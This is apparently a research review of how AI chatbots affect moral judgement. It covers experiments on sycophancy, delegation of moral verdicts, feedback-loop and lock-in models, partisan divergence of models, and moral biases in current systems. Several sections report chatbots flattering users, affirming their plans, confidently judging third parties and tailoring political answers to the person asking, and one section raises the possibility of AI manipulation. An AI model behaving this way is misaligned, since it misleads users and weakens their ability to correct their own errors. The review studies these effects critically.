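The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that sycophancy can undermine people's capacity to correct themselves. They measured only what people thought and intended straight after reading a reply or talking to a chatbot. They also compared support with criticism and had no neutral group, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who came away surer of themselves may have been right.

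*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one study, 1,099 people considered conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. In another study, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. These results fit the suspicion that criticism caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although the two teams didn't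 ask quite the same questions.

The three-week study did find an effect on where people look for advice. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7). When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 55 per cent chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

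When people's flaws also affect how they check their own judgement, they need someone else to notice their mistakes, and for most people this means friends and relatives. A woman who takes all her quarrels to a chatbot that agrees with her could lose the objections that used to correct her, even if her own judgement is as good as ever. In the long run, that loss might matter more than a one-point shift in her view of a quarrel.

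### How often people ask AI for moral verdicts

Experiments can't show how often people choose to hand moral questions to AI, because the experimenters decide what participants ask about. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence from 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model read and rate the conversations.

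One of the study's ratings, value judgement distortion potential, depends on how far a user delegates moral judgement to the chatbot. The rating is mild if the user occasionally asks for its opinion about values, and moderate if they regularly rely on it to say what is right and wrong. It is severe if they do so systematically, for example by declaring that they trust nobody else's ethical guidance. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was rated mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. That would be roughly 21,000, 7,000 and 700 conversations in the sample.

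In the moderate and severe cases, people most often asked the chatbot to judge someone in their lives or their own behaviour, such as whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they were wrong. The chatbot often answered confidently, calling partners toxic or telling users to leave. Users rarely argued back, and they gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

The severe rate is less certain than it looks. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. Moderate conversations are ten times as common as severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated 5 per cent of them as severe, about half of the severe ratings would be mistakes.

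The ratings also measure the risk of harm, not harm itself. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her may get good advice, or may ignore bad advice. The researchers searched the main sample for people whose value judgements had become distorted and found none. But they could recognize such a case only if the person gave some sign of it in the same conversation, such as regret, which someone whose values had changed thoroughly wouldn't feel. They did find people who had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and most of these people still held those beliefs. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that advice isn't distorting people's values.

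Anthropic also reports that, among conversations users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were delegating more, or only that different people were leaving ratings.

Even a confirmed case of disempowerment wouldn't show that somebody had become worse at moral reasoning, because *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what they are able to do. For example, someone in a hurry who lets Claude write a letter that misrepresents her values counts as disempowered, even if she could have written a better one herself.

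### A popular adviser that made no difference

People who trust AI advisers and hear mostly agreement from them might behave more selfishly. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested this with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

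Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Transcripts support the last rating, since the chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations and human advisers did so in 47 per cent. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as they did. Yet people who had talked to it gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

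This is good evidence that people can like an adviser without changing what they do, but weaker evidence that the chatbot had no effect. Maier and colleagues calculated that their results for the chatbot and for no advice were only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference as if it made one. Their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in donations from about £10 less with the chatbot to about £1 more, so the chatbot might have reduced donations by as much as a third.

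The most likely explanation is that the chatbot didn't suggest that people do anything very different. When the researchers asked it directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. It seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to, so a participant who wanted an independent opinion would have got one much closer to their own.

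Seen this way, we should expect sycophancy to leave donations unchanged, because an adviser that agrees with people doesn't offer the correction that a more independent one might have. But the human advisers didn't provide that correction either. They openly challenged people's plans in only 3 per cent of conversations. In other experiments, AI raised donations considerably when instructed to, so the result depends heavily on the adviser's goal.

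### Whether distrust of AI protects people

People might also resist AI's moral advice because they distrust machines. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or an AI model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with justifications they believed to be AI-made, whoever had written them. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall they didn't prefer the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred the AI's.

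Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI. But the participants were guessing, so their opinion of an argument could also have affected their guess about its source. Someone who dislikes an argument for sacrificing one person to save five may decide that only a machine could have written it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to choose the label themselves. Cheng and colleagues did this in one experiment, telling some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. Krügel and colleagues' labels made little difference either. So people probably do have some prejudice against AI's moral judgements, but it seems to do little to protect them from being influenced.

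The prejudice may also fade as people see more of the advice. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6 per cent of the time over that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. In a further study, people who at first resisted AI advice became more willing to take it after seeing how good the reasoning was.

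Preferring the AI's advice may be sensible, since good advice shouldn't be refused because of where it comes from. But people's preference for moral advice is poor evidence that it is right. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average". Such an average is probably a good guide to whether to invite a difficult uncle to a wedding, but following it in ancient Athens would have meant approving of slavery.

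### What a longer study would have to measure

The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks, and none tested whether people had become worse at moral reasoning. Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of those they performed without it, down from 28 per cent before. AI use wasn't assigned at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. A verdict on a quarrel also can't be checked in the way that the doctors' results could be checked against what was in the patient.

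A study of moral reasoning could test for faults that people on all sides would recognize. Participants could judge pairs of cases in different orders, to show how much the order influenced them. They could also look for an argument that counts one conviction twice, or describe a quarrel from the other person's side. Graders shouldn't know which group a participant belongs to. Some questions should leave out a crucial fact, to see whether people notice that they can't yet answer. Everyone would have to take these tests without AI's help before the study, after perhaps a year of regular AI use, and again after a few months without AI. The cases would need to be new each time.

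The researchers would also need to distinguish lost ability from lost habit. They could borrow Marcoccia and colleagues' method and pay people for careful work on half of the tests. If heavy users of AI did worse than other people on the unpaid half but just as well on the paid half, they would have kept the ability but lost the habit of using it. If they did worse on both halves, their ability would probably have declined.

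Few people would give up AI for a year, and those who agreed might be unusual. It would be easier to let everyone use a chatbot and vary how it responds. One group's chatbot could give verdicts, another's could ask questions and raise objections, and a third group could discuss the same problems with another person. Some groups' judgement might well improve, since people who spend a year answering good objections could become better at thinking of them on their own.

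The study would have to be large, because the effects may be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 for a difference of a tenth. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 in each group, and some people would drop out over a year.

A study of adults could still miss the most important effect, because adults who start taking their quarrels to a chatbot already have years of practice at working them out with other people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they have serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and some of them may never get that practice. Researchers couldn't ethically assign teenagers to a flattering chatbot for several years, but they could compare schools that introduce AI advisers at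 different times.

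## Can people and AI systems lock in each other's errors?

Experiments on AI advice usually treat the adviser as fixed, but companies train new versions of their systems partly on what people write and which answers people prefer. AI has already advised many of those people, so if the advice contained an error, the next version may learn the error from them and pass it on.

Suppose a chatbot tells a hundred nurses that loyalty comes before reporting a colleague who drinks at work. Many of them repeat this online, and the chatbot's developer trains its next chatbot on their posts. The new chatbot gives the same advice more firmly because so many nurses seem to agree. A nurse who asks again feels sure of the answer because her colleagues and the chatbot all support it. But all of that support may come from a single bad answer.

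*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence no longer shifts. People and the AI double-count evidence, because each treats the other's repetition of its own beliefs as independent support. The philosopher who supported her conclusion with a theory she believed only because of that conclusion made the same mistake on her own.

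### A model of the loop

Qiu and colleagues model the loop mathematically with N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number.

1. At each step, every agent measures the number, with some random error. The average of an agent's own measurements is its private estimate, and its confidence in this estimate grows in proportion to how many it has made.
2. The AI combines its private estimate with everyone's overall estimates. It counts each person's confidence at only a fraction of its stated value, and this fraction, λ₁, is the AI's trust in people.
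3. Each person combines their private estimate with the AI's overall estimate, counting the AI's confidence at a fraction λ₂, which is people's trust in the AI. People don't talk to one another.
4. At the next step, the AI learns people's new overall estimates, which now include its own earlier advice.

If each person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁. When people hear its new estimate, their confidence rises by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, although nobody has measured anything new. With each round of this feedback, the increases get smaller if this product is less than 1 and larger if it is more than 1.

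Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that the probability of this is zero if the product is greater than 1. With 101 agents, trust of 0.08 each way gives 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64, and only about 1 per cent of an original unit of confidence remains after ten round trips. Trust of 0.12 each way gives 1.44, and the original unit grows to 38 units after ten round trips. Confidence from real measurements grows much more slowly, so new measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group settles on a false value with increasing certainty.

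Trust in the AI isn't harmful in itself. When trust is 0.08, each person's estimate eventually becomes as accurate as if they had made about eight times as many measurements alone, because the AI passes on what the other people have found.

The false value may also be very close to the truth. With trust at 0.12 and random errors, the equations imply that the group typically misses by only about 4 per cent of the usual error in a single measurement. Errors that everyone makes at the same time are more serious. In this example, the first ten steps account for about 84 per cent of the final estimate. If every measurement in those steps was 10 too high and every later one was accurate, the group would remain 8.4 too high forever. Moral errors are often shared in this way, since people who grow up in the same society tend to make the same ones.

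Meanwhile, each person's private estimate keeps getting closer to the truth. Anyone could escape the error by ignoring the AI, but they see no reason to, because the AI seems much more certain than their own measurements.

### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 101 agents it requires trust of only a little over 0.1 each way. But they note that trust may fall as the group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI counted the hundred people together as one independent witness, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the product would equal λ₂. People would then have to trust the AI more than themselves for an error to lock in. The same would be true with millions of users, so the threshold depends less on how many people use an AI than on whether it counts them as separate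 witnesses.

The people in the model discount the AI's opinion but never subtract the part of it that came from them. Subtracting their own part would hardly help, because most of what the AI repeats comes from other people. With 100 people and trust of 0.12, it would lower the product only from 1.44 to 1.43. To stop the double counting, the AI would have to learn what people would have thought without its advice.

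The model also assumes that there is a true number and that everyone keeps receiving evidence about it. A moral realist could treat moral experience as a kind of measurement, though it is unclear whether its errors cancel out. If values depend on the valuer, there may be no single number for everyone to find. A subjectivist could still object if the loop made people's values depend mostly on which opinions were common when it began, since few people would want their values settled that way.

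Qiu and colleagues extend the result to people who trust the AI to different degrees and whose trust changes slowly, as long as their combined trust stays above the threshold, though a scandal could push it below. They also mention forces missing from the model, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court judge, had betrayed her ideals by not retiring when she was ill. The same model also played an "authority" that drew its opinions from those of the simulated people. In each round, the people consulted the authority and then updated their own opinions. On all four topics the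 group came to agree, usually near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One transcript shows the double counting. A simulated person began with the opinion that Ginsburg's decision was selfish, and the authority repeated it word for word. The simulated person cited this as confirmation and concluded that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

But double counting doesn't explain why the groups ended up at the extremes. In the mathematical model, each estimate is a weighted average of measurements, so a group whose opinions are evenly balanced should finish near the middle. In the Ginsburg simulation, opinions averaged about 0.5 at first and ended around 0.9. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they described the authority as an expert and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. The simulated people also received no new evidence,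 so the simulation couldn't show whether they would have resisted it.

To study real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree of broader and narrower topics, and measured how widely the concepts were spread. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

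Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, although the diversity of all concepts together fell for both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some diversity may increase because people discover more uses for the systems. They also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly agreed, though results for one version were mixed. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

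This is weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell at the switches. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. Their measures also track which subjects people raise, not their opinions on those subjects. If everyone began defending the death penalty, the measures might not change, because its defenders and opponents mention many of the same concepts.

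### Whose opinions the loop amplifies

Another model shows how a feedback loop could distort beliefs without making anyone overconfident. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of information and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI learns a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper measures how far their consensus is from a simple average of what they knew at the start.

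Suppose people belong to a majority or a minority and listen mostly to their own group. The majority's opinions already get too much weight, and an AI that retrains quickly learns this distortion and repeats it to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed of retraining, almost no way of weighting the two groups in the training data improves the consensus across the whole range of societies they consider, while below that speed some weightings do.

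Changing the training weights does not reliably correct the imbalance. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80 per cent of the training weight makes the consensus worse, and the effect grows as the groups mix less. Favouring the minority can also make the consensus worse. When people rely only a little on the AI, favouring the minority helps if the groups are moderately separate, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and fails if they hardly mix.

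Acemoglu and colleagues find that learning improves on every topic when there are several specialized AIs, each learning about one topic from the people who know it first-hand. The result depends on the assumption that each AI has the most influence on the people it learns from. The idea makes sense for local hospitals or labour markets, but it is less clear who has first-hand knowledge of a moral question.

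### Why fresh human data may not help

Engineers already worry about a related problem called model collapse, in which AI systems trained on other AI systems' output gradually lose information about the original human data. They can respond by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text and paying people to write new material. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that these measures can keep machine-written text out of the data but can't make the people who produce the data independent of AI again. A nurse who writes an essay without AI may still repeat what a chatbot told her last year.

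If this is right, nobody can easily supply a record of what people would think without AI, which the mathematical loop needs. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that it is still unclear how far people let AI decide important matters for them. Most of the studies they cite concern people's intentions or their own reports of using AI.

Even before AI, people were never fully independent of one another. Newspapers, schools and churches have long taught people opinions and then treated the popularity of those opinions as support for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno mention the printing press as an earlier loop of this kind, but think AI is different because it is faster, operates at a different scale and has most of its influence in private. People also keep some independence as long as they learn from events. A nurse who sees a patient harmed by a drunk colleague has evidence that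 didn't come from a chatbot, though a chatbot may have shaped how she interprets it.

Text written before chatbots is free of their influence but records older values. An AI trained mainly on such text would avoid repeating opinions that people got from chatbots, but it might keep people from outgrowing older ones.

### Assistants that remember who people used to be

Personal assistants could have a similar effect on individuals. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose assistants learn their values while social norms keep changing. At each step, a person's values move part of the way towards the new norms and part of the way back towards the assistant's estimate of them. The assistant also updates its estimate, but more slowly than her values change.

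Under the paper's default settings, at each step a person closes 5 per cent of the gap between her values and the norms and moves 10 per cent of the way towards the assistant's picture of her, while the assistant corrects 10 per cent of its error about her. If the norms change steadily and other people don't influence her, she ends up 40 steps behind them, compared with 20 if she had no assistant. If she moves 50 per cent of the way towards the assistant's picture at each step instead, she ends up 120 steps behind.

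In both cases the assistant's picture of her is only ten steps out of date, so it seems to understand her equally well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. People in the model decide whether to use an assistant by how well it matches their own values, and at the default settings she would use it more than 99 per cent of the time. She can't tell from the match whether she and the assistant have both fallen behind. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the small mismatch she might have noticed.

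The trap can slow down a whole society if its norms also depend on what people value. If norms move towards people's average values at the same 5 per cent rate, they change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. Giving everyone an assistant with the default settings reduces that speed from a half to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call the combined effect double stagnation.

Part of this result follows from the model's assistants storing what people used to value but never telling them anything new, so any influence they have can only hold people back. A real assistant might introduce its user to an unfamiliar argument or way of life. The model also treats new norms as the right ones to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. They suggest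 that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user falls behind, but it would need to distinguish progress from decline to do so.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines a related fault in today's assistants, in which an assistant follows what it has learned about a user instead of her current instruction. For example, an assistant might keep putting meat in a woman's meal plans after she has asked for vegetarian ones, because she used to enjoy steak. She would probably notice this, but a subtler influence on her opinions would be harder to detect.

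### Several loops instead of one

People's choice of AI may depend on their politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found similar sorting between two fact-checking bots, with 89 per cent of the liberals choosing the left-leaning bot and 64 per cent of the conservatives choosing the right-leaning one.

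To test the effects of such sorting, Törnberg and colleagues trained two identical copies of each of three language models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The differences followed party lines on average in every run.

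Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four AI systems, each of which learned from its own users. Small initial differences between the systems often grew, because each attracted a more partisan audience and then learned from it. But the differences grew only when users cared enough about political fit and the systems responded strongly enough to feedback.

The experiments show that such a spiral is possible, but they don't show that one has begun. The 90 per cent audiences were deliberately extreme, and with milder training two of the language models diverged on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. Nobody has tested whether real users would notice the differences this training produced and choose accordingly.

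A single system could also form separate loops with different users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared the answers of six language models with those of Democrats and Republicans in opinion surveys. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of questions when the models had no information about who was asking. This fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. A liberal and a conservative who use the same chatbot may therefore each hear their own side's opinions from a source that seems neutral.

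Splitting one loop into two could make lock-in less likely. If the 100 people in the earlier example divided equally between two AIs and trust stayed at 0.12, the product for each loop would be 50 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.72, below the threshold. But people may trust an AI more if it shares their politics. If people's trust in their AI rose to 0.2, the product would be 1.2, and each group could lock in a different error.

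Companies could keep their systems from drifting apart by pooling feedback from all users. When Törnberg and colleagues did this with a small language model, the share of questions on which the two copies disagreed fell from 32 to 4 per cent. But pooling recreates the single loop, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each group gets. Two groups whose AIs give opposite answers have a reason to wonder which of them is wrong. If a single loop locked in an error, people would agree with one another and with the AI, and would probably take this as a sign that they were right.

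## Could AI systems do moral reflection better than people?

An AI system that reasoned well about ethics could correct people's errors instead of making them permanent. If a chatbot gave nurses advice about a drunk colleague based on a bad argument, a better system might find the flaw no matter how many nurses had come to agree with the advice.

### The hopeful case

AI systems have some advantages over people that don't depend on being wiser. A philosopher who has read Push before Switch can't find out what she would have said if she had read Switch first, but an engineer can give each case to a fresh copy of an AI system. The engineer can also give Anna and Ben's three arguments to six copies, each in a different order, and see whether the order changes the verdict. AI systems can also compare a principle with thousands of cases without getting tired, and they may find arguments that no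 person has thought of.

Running a system many times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If the system answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes in different runs are unrelated, the majority of 101 runs will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the mistakes come from a flaw in its training, all 101 runs may make the same mistake.

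In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even systems that fell short would probably get closer than people do. Philosophy needs few experiments, so it could advance quickly once thinking took few resources. Evolution shaped people to reproduce rather than to philosophize, yet they know some things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after receding out of sight. If people acquired such knowledge as a by-product of being clever, engineers who aim for it directly might build systems that do better.

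The comparison with evolution is weaker for ethics than for stars, because philosophers still disagree about most of ethics. Adelstein thinks they have at least ruled out some theories, such as the view that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. According to a sceptical post on Leiter Reports (2026), theories that philosophers have supposedly refuted keep coming back, and value and obligation presuppose human feelings. Adelstein considers a similar worry, that a system unable to feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. It could still learn this from human writing, as current models seem to have done. If that wasn't enough, people could build conscious AI systems to do the reflecting, though they would then owe those systems some moral concern.

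In an interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, Adelstein defends handing high-stakes decisions to AI as the most likely route to a great future. They discuss several forms this could take, including elected AI representatives, and whether people should be able to take back control. Reversibility seems important because Adelstein estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI systems can't find the right answers even in principle, and people might learn this only after the handover.

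### How good the philosophy has to be

Carlsmith's 2026 essay on human-like philosophy sets a lower target, which is for AI systems to do philosophy in a way people would endorse on reflection. He treats philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will have to do constantly. For example, people know roughly what honesty requires of a friend, but not of a machine that can predict how a listener will react to every possible phrasing. To meet the target, an AI system needs both the capability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually, because a superintelligence would know how people would extend their own ethics. He worries more that it would reason in some other way despite knowing this.

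He writes "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no correct method, at least in ethics. People's existing values may not settle whether to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of extending those values may give different answers. People could still care that AI systems extend their values in a human way. Teaching a system to do this might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. A moral realist may find this standard too low, since a system could meet it and still reproduce a human mistake.

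Carlsmith rejects several stronger demands.

- Some people think an AI system's values must be exactly right, so that it would be safe even as ruler of the universe. Carlsmith replies that nobody should be building such a ruler. People need systems that follow instructions and help them handle later problems.
- Others think that every concept a system uses must survive unlimited optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that even a machine meant to make paperclips would end up making odd objects that only it counts as paperclips. Carlsmith answers that a concept has to withstand only the pressure a system actually puts on it. A system that tries to be honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, will meet fewer odd cases.
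- Another demand is that people solve the problems of consciousness, decision theory and metaethics now, or at least find a procedure that is sure to solve them. Carlsmith thinks people need only take the next few steps well.

He adds that the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, is easy to recognize as bad without sophisticated philosophy. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disastrous results.

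Dai sets a much higher standard, and thinks people need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough that everyone agrees on the right way to reflect. No account of moral reasoning has ever come close to producing such agreement, so if Dai is right, the outlook is poor. Carlsmith's target is more realistic, but it depends on people being able to notice and correct the mistakes that AI systems make.

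Manipulation could prevent that, and Carlsmith treats it as an exception. An AI system that is unsure whether some way of talking to people is manipulative can't always settle the question by asking them. It may foresee that their answer will depend on how it phrases the question, so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask. People can't leave this problem to wiser systems, because they will be working with persuasive systems while they try to build wiser ones.

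### Grading philosophy

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so developers can train an AI system by rewarding only correct proofs. They can check a weather forecast by waiting a day. Nobody can check a moral conclusion in either way, and Carlsmith accepts that even a consensus among philosophers is a poor substitute. Developers have to rely on people's opinions of the system's arguments, so training may reward whatever sounds right to those people.

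Suppose raters' scores depend equally on how sound an argument is and on how appealing it is for irrelevant reasons, such as elegant prose, and that the two are unrelated and each follows a bell curve. If a system writes ten arguments and the raters keep the one with the highest score, that argument will on average be 1.1 standard deviations above average in both soundness and irrelevant appeal. If they choose from 1,000 arguments, both figures rise to about 2.3. Choosing from more arguments therefore produces a sounder winner, but it also makes the raters overestimate that winner more. If irrelevant appeal varies twice as much as soundness, the winner of 1,000 is on average only 1.4 standard deviations above average in soundness and 2.9 above average in appeal.

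In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argues that human ratings aren't safe against a system with superhuman optimization power. Dai also thinks that a system could look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. Since philosophers disagree so much, many of their beliefs must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole mix of traditions, errors included. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

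Adelstein proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, until some of the systems become slightly better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it. The plan relies on the fact that people can often recognize better philosophy than they can write. Many students, for example, can see that Derek Parfit is a better philosopher than they are.

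According to the summary of their conversation on Forethought, Moorhouse doubts that this repeated self-grading works as well as it needs to, and the two discuss whether people could tell if an AI system was superhuman at philosophy. The example of Parfit is less reassuring than it looks, because students meet his arguments after other philosophers have spent decades attacking them, and they know his reputation. Without that help, a student might be much worse at telling Parfit from an equally fluent crank. Small faults could also build up over the generations. If each generation of graders passed on 95 per cent of what makes reasoning good and replaced the rest with its own tastes, only about 36 per cent would be left after 20 generations. Graders could preserve more by repairing earlier faults, but only if they noticed them.

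### How current systems answer moral questions

Some evidence already suggests that training on people's ratings can make moral judgement worse. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared AI models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in moral dilemmas they showed a stronger bias towards doing nothing, known as omission bias.

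In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while the human participants weren't. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when a nurse asks whether to report her colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet.

To find where the biases came from, the researchers compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version trained to be a chatbot had strong biases, while the version without this training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concluded that asking people to rate a model's responses isn't enough to detect such faults. A rater may find a single cautious "no" sensible, because the inconsistency appears only when someone asks the opposite question. This supports Dai's worry about ratings,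 though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do this only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that advises the driver to do nothing in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second.

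The models did this in 6 to 55 per cent of the dilemmas. In three model families, the larger version did it less often than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it made the opposite mistake in 23 per cent of the dilemmas, advising stepping in both times. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues had selected cases on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30 per cent for the selected dilemmas and 17 per cent for a random sample of the cases they started from.

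More thinking didn't always help. The models leaned less towards inaction and were more consistent when they stated a moral principle before answering, but they leaned more towards inaction when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models first chose inaction because they were uncertain and then found reasons for it, much as Haidt thinks people do.

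Newer models have subtler faults. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The form of the question biased every model in some way. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action about 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", though some data for this figure are missing. Nearly all of the difference came from the word "no" and the order of the two options.

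GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same test until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. With those labels, it favoured the answer that affirmed the question, by up to 42 points. Extended reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

Huang's other results are more encouraging. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. When models answered in their own words, they reached a decision in 97.5 per cent of cases, and these decisions mostly matched their ratings on a numerical scale. So the models seem to have fairly stable moral opinions, which a yes-or-no question can hide. A person who wants moral advice from a chatbot would do better to ask for a full answer than for a yes or no.

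Stable opinions can still differ widely between systems. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of two OpenAI models to 1,000 requests for each of two trolley cases. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini, which was built to reason before answering, advised pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. The models were also trained differently, so a utilitarian couldn't conclude from these results alone that better reasoning had led o1-mini closer to the truth.

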